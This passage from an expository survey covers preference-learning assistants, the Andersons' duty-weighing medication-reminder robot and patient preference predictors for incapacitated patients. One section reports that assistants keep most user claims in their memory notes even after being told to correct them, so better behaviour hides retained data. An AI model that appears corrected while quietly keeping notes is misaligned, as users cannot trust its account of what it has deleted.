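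In one version, GPT-5 wrote a profile of each user from summaries of all their sessions. These profiles covered 51.67% of the user's true preferences on average. Two people who looked through 60 of the sessions, with direct statements of the preference removed, identified 85.83% on average, so the sessions usually contained enough evidence and the model missed much of it.

The best agent completed 7.7% of the tasks with no profile and 17.7% with a reconstructed one. When it had to find the relevant sessions and infer the preference itself, it completed 15.6%. It completed 68.3% with the user's complete true profile and 82.9% with only the preference that mattered for the task, so even an assistant with a perfect memory still has to pick the right entry. Agents often confused filtering with sorting. For example, an agent would sort products by price when the user wanted to exclude some of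 them.

Shin and colleagues used models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, so newer models may do better. Each preference also appeared in only one session, which made the test harder. Dana's assistant has two years of bookings to learn from, though none from a family holiday.

An assistant can also learn from how users respond to it. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides when to offer help. Coco counts an offer as right if the user accepts it and wrong if the user dismisses it. Learning from these responses alone could teach Coco to stay silent, since users can't dismiss an offer it never makes. So it also looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user got stuck, repeated the same steps or asked an AI for help.

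The researchers tested Coco with ten people for a week. Its F1 score, the combination of precision and recall that Long and colleagues also used for DoubleAgents, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This is encouraging because the users weren't simulated, but the result concerns only when to offer help. A dismissal is also harder to interpret than a spoken correction. If Dana closes a window that offers to book a hotel, she may dislike the hotel, have booked one already or be in the middle of a phone call.

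### Questions that pay off later

If the assistant can learn so little from behavior, it can ask the user. Under the act-or-ask rule from the Lisbon example, the assistant weighs the burden of a question against its benefit to the current task. An assistant with a memory can also use the answer in later tasks, so some questions are more worthwhile than they would seem under that rule.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, value a question by adding up its expected benefit over future tasks and subtracting the burden of asking once, which includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private. Suppose that knowing whether Dana likes aisle seats is worth $0.30 per flight, and that asking her costs the equivalent of $0.50. An assistant that weighed each trip separately would never ask, even though the answer would be worth $3.60 over the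 next 12 trips.

They tested this with simulated users who had hidden profiles. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and fitted the question budget were like Dana's aisle seat. An assistant that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of these, while their method learned 80.3%. Asking about everything was worse overall than never asking, because many answers were never useful enough to justify the effort. Preference drift weakens the case for asking early, since an answer that goes out of date after three trips can't help with all 12.

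### Correcting the notes themselves

A user who finds a bad note can tell the assistant that the note is wrong or edit it directly. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compares these approaches in OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, two assistants that people can run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps. Its benchmark covers claims that an assistant accepts from its user, saves in its notes and relies on later.

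Running on MiniMax-M3, OpenClaw saved 23.6% of the claims and Hermes-Agent saved 22.8%. A strong instruction given before the assistant wrote to its memory cut both figures to about 14%, while a weak warning lowered them by only two or three percentage points.

Once a claim was in the notes, correcting the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two messages for editing the notes reduced failures in later tasks from 36.5% to 30.9% for OpenClaw and from 35.3% to 29.9% for Hermes-Agent. These final rates are slightly below those in the single-session comparison runs, which suggests that the edits undid most of the harm the notes had added.

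Yet about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after those two messages, so a user can't conclude from better behavior that the assistant has deleted something. If Dana tells her assistant to forget about cheap flights, she needs to check the notes afterward to know whether the line is gone. Checking matters even more if the note is private, because it can be a problem even if the assistant never uses it.

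### Checking a policy by watching it

Reading the assistant's notes won't show Dana what it has learned if it stores that as numerical weights. One version of Coco adjusts its model's weights based on the user's reactions, while another keeps a list of written instructions. Dana can still watch what the assistant does, but it is hard to choose which of thousands of possible situations to watch.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. On an empty highway, a self-driving car can speed up or slow down a little without consequence. If the car in front brakes hard, it has to brake too. A state s is critical if

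max over a of Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of how well things will turn out if it takes action a, and t is a threshold. The left side is the estimated loss from acting at random instead of choosing the best action.

Suppose Dana's assistant judges flights only by total price. For a trip to Chicago with fares of $200 and $220, the cheaper flight is $10 below the average. For Lisbon, with totals of $1,640 and $2,080, it is $220 below. With a threshold of $50, only the Lisbon choice counts as critical, so Dana would see the assistant choose the 5 a.m. flight with the long layover and could object before it bought anything.

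But the assistant would have picked out Lisbon because of the difference in price. If both flights cost the same, that difference would be zero and the trip would not appear among the critical states, even though the layover matters just as much to Dana. She would have to notice that the trip was missing from the list.

Huang and colleagues found that people are better at spotting a wrong action than a missing state. In their first study, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. Those who saw a critical state with a wrong action trusted the policy significantly less, but people who saw a set with an important state missing gave about the same ratings as those who saw a correct set.

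In the second study, 60 people judged two driving policies. The policies crashed at similar rates, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to take control significantly more often from the less trained one. People who had seen a minute of driving or a random selection of situations did not. The difference in trust ratings was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

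### Did the correction help?

A user who has just corrected an assistant wants to know whether it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell. They asked 280 people to correct a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. The participants judged the agent by a scoring system the researchers gave them, not their own preferences.

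After each of five rounds, the software chose the policy from a ready-made set that best matched the person's corrections so far. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy was better only 65% of the time, averaged over 18 boards.

The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where they had just made corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

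When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of the choices in the third group were correct, compared with 42.0% in the group that saw the original board. That group did worse than chance, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. The corrections came from the original board, so the new policy often did better there, and people took this as a sign of general improvement. They judged that board well, correctly recognizing 89.8% of improvements on it.

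The third group's agents also performed better, averaging 9.77 points compared with 8.11 for the group that received every update automatically. But participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration, and they rated the original board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent's behavior.

For Dana, another trip to Chicago is the equivalent of the original board. If she corrects a Chicago booking and the next one is fine, she has learned very little about how the assistant will book a trip to Lisbon. A better test would run the assistant with the old and new versions of its stored preferences on a wide range of past and invented trips, without buying anything, and show her the trips where its choice of flight changes.

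Solomon and colleagues used the true scoring system to find the most revealing board. Dana's assistant can't do the same, because if it knew exactly how she scored flights, it wouldn't need her corrections. It can still find trips where its versions from before and after a correction rank flights differently, and let her decide which flight is better. This would miss any mistake that both versions make, such as ignoring a layover.

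## A medication reminder that follows an explicit ethical principle

The assistants described so far are meant to do what their user wants. But a robot that reminds people to take their medicine may have a reason to go against the user's wishes, for example by telling a nurse about a refused dose. Even a perfect record of the user's preferences wouldn't show whether it should do so.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have worked on this problem since the 2000s. They named their eldercare system EthEl, for "ethical eldercare", and programmed its approach to medication reminders into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics.

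Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a full version of EthEl at work in an assisted living facility. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is talking with someone and says he'll take it later, so EthEl accepts the delay and continues its rounds. When EthEl reminds him again, he will soon be in a lot of pain if he doesn't take the medicine. He ignores the reminder, so EthEl explains the problem and, when he still doesn't answer, tells a nurse.

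### Duties that can outweigh each other

EthEl's design relies on prima facie duties, obligations that each hold unless a stronger one outweighs them. The philosopher W. D. Ross described the concept in 1930. For example, people should keep their promises, but should break a trivial one if that would prevent serious harm. Defenders of this view gave no general rule for which duty takes priority, but thought the answer was obvious in particular cases. The Andersons tried to derive a rule from such cases.

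The medication-reminder robot described in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010) balanced three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a positive score for a duty it satisfies and a negative score for one it violates. An overseer, typically a physician, tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the medicine's expected benefit and how long it would take to lose that benefit.

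The robot uses these entries to change the scores over time. If a missed dose could do 2 points of harm after four hours and the harm builds evenly, it reaches 0.5 points after one hour and 1.5 after three. Early on, another reminder would mostly be nagging, which counts against respect for autonomy. The robot reminds the patient once reminding ranks above waiting under its principle, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

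Electric Elves also treated waiting as worse the longer it went on, but it combined all advantages and disadvantages into a single total. The Andersons keep the duties separate and use a principle to decide which one takes priority.

### Four cases and a principle

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) is a program that works out an explicit ethical principle in a dialogue with an ethicist. It uses inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples labeled true or false. The program searches for a rule that fits every true example and no false one, and expresses it as a set of logical conditions that a person can read.

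The rule must determine when one action is ethically preferable to another. Each case provides a true example ("telling the overseer is preferable to not telling"), and swapping the two actions provides a false one. For each duty, GenEth subtracts the second action's score from the first's to get the difference, Δ.

In the first case, the patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. Telling the overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and not telling scores −1, so Δharm is 1 − (−1) = 2. Swapping the two actions gives a false example, with a Δharm of −2. GenEth starts with the rule Δharm ≥ −2, which both examples satisfy. It then raises the minimum to −1, which excludes the false example, and stops. Keeping the rule as loose as the cases allow lets it cover situations nobody has entered.

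| Case | Agreed action | What the ethicist had to add |
|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses a dose and will come to harm without it | Tell the overseer | A duty to prevent harm |
| The dose has a small benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Don't tell | Duties to do good and to respect autonomy |
| The dose has a considerable benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Tell the overseer | A wider scale for benefit, from −2 to 2 |
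| The dose has a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond at all | Tell the overseer | A duty to maintain interaction |

The ethicist made the last two additions to resolve contradictions between cases. The third case had the same scores as the second but the opposite answer. GenEth detected this and prompted the ethicist to change one of the answers or identify a difference between the cases. The fourth case contradicted an earlier one in the same way, until the ethicist added that silence is different from a refusal.

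After four cases, GenEth prefers one action to another if at least one of these clauses is true:

- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δinteraction ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1

Δharm refers to the duty to prevent harm, so a higher number is better. For a dose with a small benefit, telling the overseer scores 1 for benefit and not telling scores −1. The difference of 2 is too low to satisfy the third clause. A considerable benefit gives a difference of 4, which is enough. If the patient refuses a dose with a small benefit, telling the overseer also fails the last clause because Δautonomy is −2, so the robot accepts the refusal.

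With only four cases, GenEth is less likely to make the mistakes that Friday's decision trees made with so little data. Those trees could pick irrelevant attributes, whereas an ethicist chose every duty in GenEth because it mattered. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that an earlier system, MedEthEx, also needed only four training cases to produce a principle covering all 18 possible combinations of three duties. The principle's judgments about most of those combinations are still extrapolations, and *GENETH* describes its own system's judgments about untested cases as provisional.

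### Warn, notify or leave the patient alone

A later version of the robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging a patient who has been still for too long, warning that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and looking for another task. It rates each action on seven duties. In an example in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding the patient ranks first. Reminding scores 1 for honoring commitments, and the other five actions each score −1.

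*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) works through a case in which the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. The table shows three of the six actions and the four duties for which at least one of them has a nonzero score. A score of 1 means that the action satisfies the duty to some extent, 2 means to a large extent, and negative scores mean violations.

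| Action | Staying ready for work | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is one point better. The robot's principle now has ten clauses. One makes an action preferable if it is at least as good as the alternative on six duties and no more than one point worse on readiness. Warning meets this condition when compared with notifying, which itself meets none of the ten clauses. The robot therefore warns first and notifies the overseer only if the patient doesn't respond positively.

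Looking for another task amounts to accepting the refusal. Warning scores two points better than this on preventing harm and one point better on readiness, but two points worse on doing good and one point worse on autonomy. A different clause decides between them, requiring a gain of at least one point in preventing harm and limiting losses in some other duties, such as to two points for doing good. Its limit for autonomy is four points, the largest loss the scale allows, so no loss of autonomy can rule out an action.

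If an action prevents more harm and stays within the other limits, no loss of autonomy can rule it out. Many people would accept this for a life-saving drug, but the clause applies equally when the difference in harm is a single point, and a patient might well object to that.

### From the action back to the cases

A patient whose refusal is overridden at least has something specific to object to. The Andersons want to trace a robot's action to the reason it was right, whereas CALO could trace an action to an instruction and its source. Each decision depends on particular clauses of the principle, and GenEth can display every case that a clause covers. The robot could therefore explain that missing the dose might do harm, that preventing harm outweighs the patient's wish in this situation, and that ethicists reached the same conclusion about a patient who refused a medicine needed to avoid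 harm.

This would help a patient check the decision. She might accept the comparison, or she might reply that her medicine only makes her more comfortable, in which case the robot has used the wrong scores. She could also accept the facts but reject the ethicists' conclusion. If the robot told her only that it was following its ethical principle, she couldn't tell whether to dispute the scores or the conclusion.

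When Liao and colleagues studied the robot, it couldn't give such explanations because its software left much of the reasoning implicit. They rewrote its decisions as arguments that can attack one another. For example, the scores for warning, together with the clause on harm, form an argument against charging the battery. No argument defeats warning, so it remains the chosen action. Liao and colleagues had not yet connected the clauses to the original cases in this system, so a patient could learn which duty prevailed but not which precedent supported it.

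The usefulness of an explanation also depends on which clause it cites. To explain the choice of warning over notifying, Liao and colleagues cite the clause that requires warning to be roughly as good as notifying on every duty, which doesn't explain why warning is better. A second clause, also true here, requires a gain in autonomy and would make a much more useful explanation.

### Tested on ethicists

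The Nao prototype could find a patient, walk over, bring the medicine, talk and send the email. Anderson and Anderson believed it was the first robot to choose its actions using an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the later version, both in simulation and on a real robot.

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched those based on GenEth's principles 123 times out of 140, or 88%. A majority of the ethicists chose the matching answer on every question, and all five did on 17.

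This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the system, and correct answers to those show only that the learning worked. The test covered GenEth's earlier principle for medication reminders, not the later robot's ten clauses.

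The Andersons report no trial with patients, so their results don't show whether patients would take more medicine, understand the robot's reasons or feel that it respected them. A patient might also start saying "later" instead of "no" after noticing that a refusal led to a warning, much as some Electric Elves users began arriving early for meetings.

### Judgments inside the numbers

The calculation is exact, but people decide its inputs. For the later robot, the project's ethicist supplied example situations with scores, and a decision tree learned to score other situations. Ten yes-or-no facts describe each situation, which allows 1,024 combinations, though some could never occur. The tree therefore has to generalize from the examples, and it can over-generalize before the robot uses the principle to make any comparison.

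Small changes to the scores can reverse the decision. If the harm column contained only zeros, as it might for a medicine that only provides comfort, the same ten clauses would rank "look for another task" first, and the robot would leave the patient alone. In the Nao prototype, the physician's estimate of harm therefore largely determines whether the robot accepts a patient's refusal.

The Andersons' best reply is that the judgments are visible. Anyone can find the disputed number and change it, and GenEth flags when two answers conflict. That is an advantage over a model whose values nobody can read. But visibility doesn't help with reasons that have no number. The overseer's entries listed in Scientific American cover the harm of missing a dose but not the harm of taking it, so if a patient refuses a pill because it makes her dizzy, the robot doesn't take that good reason into account.

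The Andersons' seven duties don't include privacy either, although notifying an overseer discloses something private about the patient. Draper and Sorell's *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, written for a European care-robot project, lists privacy separately from autonomy among the values for assessing such a robot.

Another objection is that agreement among ethicists isn't consent. Anderson and Anderson argue in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that a machine shouldn't operate in an area where ethicists can't agree. They also expect people to agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Their rule would keep robots out of the most controversial decisions, but it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. If agreement had to be unanimous, the system would have qualified on only 17 of the 28 test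 questions.

Even if ethicists all agree that a robot may report a patient's refusal to take medication when harm is likely, a particular patient may have told her doctor that she doesn't want anyone informed. The Andersons include respect for her autonomy as a score, so her objection is one of several considerations. If the robot needed her consent before reporting, her objection could prevent the report altogether.

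### When the robot misreads the patient

A sound principle also fails if the robot has the facts wrong. The version that Liao and colleagues started from treated every sensor report as true. In their example, the robot's sensors report that the battery is both low and full. They add rules to resolve the conflict. A low battery rules out a full one, and a full battery rules out a low one unless the battery is behaving abnormally. In the example it is behaving abnormally, so the robot concludes that the charge is low. The robot still warns the patient first, because preventing harm outweighs recharging even when the need to recharge is greater.

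This check catches only errors that contradict something else. If a patient says "I've had it already" and the robot records a refusal, the record still looks consistent. The robot then issues a warning that would be correct if the patient had actually refused.

Speech is especially easy to misinterpret. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, by London, Razin and colleagues, describes a failure of moral discernment, in which an assistant doesn't recognize that something is morally important, or how important it is. In their example, a doctor urges a woman named Ann to change her diet. Ann answers, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" Given their earlier conversations, this means she has agreed to see a dietitian, but an assistant that has only her literal words to go on could miss the commitment.

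Asking Ann to confirm what she meant would catch some of these errors. But an assistant that missed the commitment wouldn't ask about it, and one that checked every remark would soon create more work than it saved. London and colleagues point out that people with declining memory or attention would have to supervise the assistant using the same abilities it is supposed to support. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment.

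### Who can overrule it

Suppose Dana's father lives in an assisted living facility and refuses his evening pill because it makes him dizzy. He doesn't want anyone told. Dana wants to hear about every missed dose, and his doctor wants to hear only if he misses two in a row.

The system can use the Andersons' principle to compare notifying an overseer with staying silent, but the principle doesn't determine who the overseer should be. In their design, the ethicist supplies the cases and the overseer enters the medical facts. The father can refuse or postpone a dose, but he can't change the scores or cancel a notification. Dana has no defined role unless someone makes her the overseer.

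EthEl assists the facility's staff, but the father has to live with its decisions, so it isn't clear whom the robot works for. London and colleagues argue that anyone providing this kind of help has a fiduciary obligation, meaning a duty to put the recipient's interests first, because the help involves sensitive matters, the recipient is vulnerable if it goes wrong, and he can't effectively supervise it. On this view, neither the facility's convenience nor Dana's peace of mind is enough to justify a report.

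However, London and colleagues consider only assistants that older people buy and operate themselves, and leave those used by relatives or carers to later work. Even in the first, simpler case, they find conflicts that a general instruction doesn't settle. Ann may be happy to let her daughter see her medical information, but not other relatives. If she suddenly needs help getting to an appointment and her daughter is away, how much may the assistant tell the others? What should it do if the appointment is with her doctor, but Ann has forbidden it to mention that she recently smoked?

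One reasonable approach is to separate the decisions that "override" combines. While the father is competent, he should decide whether to take the pill and who hears about it. The doctor should estimate the harm of missing a dose and of taking one, but that estimate shouldn't automatically give the doctor or Dana a right to be told. The father could agree in advance to exceptions, such as a call to the nurse if two missed doses would put him in immediate danger. The robot could enforce these limits as fixed constraints, like those that Electric Elves users wrote, and apply its ethical principle only to the remaining choices.

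Such an agreement gives him more control than a score for autonomy, but only if he is able to make and revise it. If his memory declines, someone has to decide whether a refusal still expresses his wishes or he has forgotten what the pill is for. The Nao prototype's designers avoided that decision by assuming that every patient was a competent adult.

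## Predicting the wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves

Suppose Dana's father has a stroke and falls into a coma. His doctors need to know whether to try to revive him if his heart stops, and he can't tell them. He also can't correct a wrong guess about his wishes, the way Dana can cancel a bad booking or a patient can argue with a robot about a pill he has refused. If he dies, nobody will ever find out that the guess was wrong.

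Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make an important decision when doctors need one. They describe a widely accepted order of priority for these cases. Doctors and relatives should first follow what the patient stated beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a written document about future treatment. If the patient left no such statement, doctors and relatives should work out what the patient would probably have wanted. They should choose whatever would benefit the patient most only if they know nothing about the patient's values.

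Ethicists call the middle step substituted judgment. A surrogate, usually a spouse or close relative, tries to choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. By this standard, Dana has to refuse resuscitation if her father would have, even if she badly wants him to live.

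### How often surrogates are wrong

Researchers test surrogates' guesses on people who can still make their own decisions, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a guess was right. They ask these people what treatment they would want in imagined scenarios, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In the same 16 studies, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's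 current health but only 58% of the time in scenarios involving dementia.

Even a high percentage can mean very little if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates guessed whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

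κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nearly everyone said yes, so chance alone would produce about 95% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18.

Couples also overestimate how well they know each other. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with their partners' statements. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about resuscitation. Of the respondents, 81.3% correctly predicted whether their partner would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. They would have done better by assuming that their partner agreed with the majority, since 94.6% of respondents didn't want such treatment themselves.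 Much of the difference between these two figures comes from the roughly 10% who answered that they had no idea.

### Predicting from similar people

The majority's view may be a better guide to a patient's wishes than a spouse's guess, and software could supply it. A Patient Preference Predictor (PPP) infers a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed an early version in which a doctor might enter that the patient is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. The program would then estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics.

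Shalowitz and colleagues didn't have the data to build this, so they tested a much simpler rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, though these cases were probably easier than average. Anyone can read the rule, and it matched the accuracy of surrogates who had often known the patient for decades, without using any information about the patient's character.

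Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a full proposal in 2014. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles for a PPP: an aid to discussion, a default that the surrogate can reject, and a stronger default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. Under the third, Dana would have to argue against the prediction to overrule it.

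*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first PPP based on machine learning. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes better than their partners did, and the best result was 70.6%.

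This is real progress, but the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone would have been. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which used the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of 1,469 older adults wanted resuscitation, so that prediction would have been right about 65% of the time.

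The answers may also be based on mistaken beliefs about survival. Only 9.3% of those 1,469 adults correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on these answers could correctly predict what Dana's father would have said and still be wrong about what he would have wanted had he known the odds.

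### A model of one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home. Paramedics revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She never wrote an advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would choose. A patient preference predictor (PPP) might predict that most women like S would want to stop the feeding. The paper proposes a personalized version, the P4, which might predict that S herself would want to continue.

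P4 would be an existing large language model that developers train further, or fine-tune, on text by or about S. The text could include her emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. It could also include answers she gave, while still well, to questions about imagined treatments, or her choices in a game that made her trade one value against another. The developers could give her medical records more influence by repeating them more often in training. P4 would estimate her treatment wishes, how certain she was of them, and how much she wanted her family involved.

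Earp and colleagues proposed P4 to inform surrogates, and they would leave the decision with relatives where the law gives it to them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed a detailed prototype.

Critics worry that surrogates who disagree with P4 will feel they have to prove it wrong, even though its predictions are only advice. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and can choose not to consult P4. In the 2024 proposal, they also acknowledge that language models' answers sound equally confident whether or not good evidence supports them, so they suggest that P4 should report how uncertain each prediction is.

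### What language models have predicted so far

Tests of language models so far fall well short of testing P4. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted 70.5% of treatment choices correctly. In another experiment, it was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a patient's earlier choices and 64% after ten, and more examples didn't help. However, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report of the same study, describes the patients as 50 simulated people with cancer.

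In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 did better with 605 simulated kidney patients, predicting 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice and 78.2% after seeing three. But a statistical formula had generated these choices about how long a kidney would work and how long the wait for a transplant would be. Approximating such a formula is much easier than working out whether S would want a feeding tube.

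The most promising result comes from a study that Earp and colleagues cite, although it isn't about medical care. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people about their lives, then had language models use the interviews to predict each person's answers to survey questions. The models matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well gets 0.85 × 80% = 68% right, the same as the average surrogate. The models were also given the interviews as input, whereas P4 would be fine-tuned on a patient's writing.

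Of these tests, only the one by Starke and colleagues compared a model with both real people's stated choices and their partners' guesses, and it didn't use a language model. Earp and colleagues suggest also testing predictors on people who are about to lose capacity, and asking them again if they recover. That wouldn't settle every case, because serious illness can change what someone wants.

There is also disagreement about what P4 should predict. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues think P4 should base its prediction on the patient's deeper values, which might favor treatment, rather than on the fear. But a P4 that did this well would score worse on any test that compared its predictions with what patients say they would choose.

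### Is the right answer enough?

Some critics say a PPP fails to respect a patient's autonomy even when it is accurate, because it relies on facts about other people. Dana's father might be furious at the idea that his doctors would let him die because most men of his age and education would want that. Demographic patterns can also have troubling causes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that used ethnicity could treat that mistrust as the patient's own wish.

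The best reply is that respecting someone includes getting their wishes right, and relatives often get them wrong. Patients also seem to care about accuracy. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. This is a good argument for showing Dana a demographic prediction when she has little else to go on, but not for letting it outweigh something her father said.

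P4 avoids much of this objection by using the patient's own words, but these may not reflect considered wishes. People post on social media to impress others or avoid criticism, and few are thinking about medical treatment when they do. Earp and colleagues reply that people can also feel pressure to sound devout or devoted to their family when they fill in an advance directive. They add that P4 doesn't have to use social media. Excluding social media solves the problem only for patients who leave better evidence, such as interviews about their values, and those patients are also the most likely to have written a directive.

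Others object that P4 would predict what a patient wants, but a surrogate needs to know why. A daughter may understand why her father hated hospitals, while a model only finds patterns in his writing. Earp and colleagues think this objection holds P4 to a higher standard than people. Many patients can't explain their own preferences. If Dana's father told her last month that he didn't want to be resuscitated, doctors would accept her report even if she didn't know why.

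Earp and colleagues add that P4 could give surrogates reasons to assess. For example, it might cite an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. This would be useful if the email exists and influenced the prediction. But a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its prediction, so Dana would need to see the email itself.

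Funer and Hempeler object more fundamentally that an advance directive is an act, like signing a contract, as well as evidence of what someone wants. Even a perfect prediction that Dana's father would sign a directive is not the same as his signing it. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and they intend P4 for cases where no adequate directive exists. In those cases, P4's prediction should be compared with Dana's guess, not with a signed directive.

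### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient left good evidence of her wishes. If she wrote clearly about life support, her family should read what she wrote. If she didn't, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from its original training data, which makes it a patient preference predictor (PPP) that only looks personalized. Because fine-tuning blends the patient's text into the model's weights, nobody can reliably tell whether a prediction reflects her writing or those patterns.

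Her hypothetical patient, Alice, has brain damage after a car crash and will be completely paralyzed if she survives. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this view online and to her family. Recently, she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept this from her family because she feared their judgment. P4 would probably predict that she wants life support, since most of her messages favor it. Giving private conversations more weight wouldn't help, because she expressed both views in private.

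Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. A doctor would ask whether Alice would want to stay alive with severe brain damage, and the software would search her messages by meaning, much as some assistants search their notes about a user. It would return her exact words for and against treatment, with the date, source and context of each. Her family and doctors could then see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend.

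The best reply to Marchegiani is that evidence can fall between clear and absent. Earp and colleagues hope P4 could infer the underlying structure of someone's preferences from everything they wrote. Suppose S left 11 independent clues, each pointing to her true wish 60% of the time. Each is weak evidence alone, but the majority will be right about 75% of the time. A family reading 11 vague messages might not combine them as well.

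But the calculation depends on the clues being independent, and Alice's aren't. If she repeated her church's teaching 200 times because she was afraid of her family's reaction, the 200 messages are closer to one clue than to 200. P4 would need to detect this, and no test has shown that it can.

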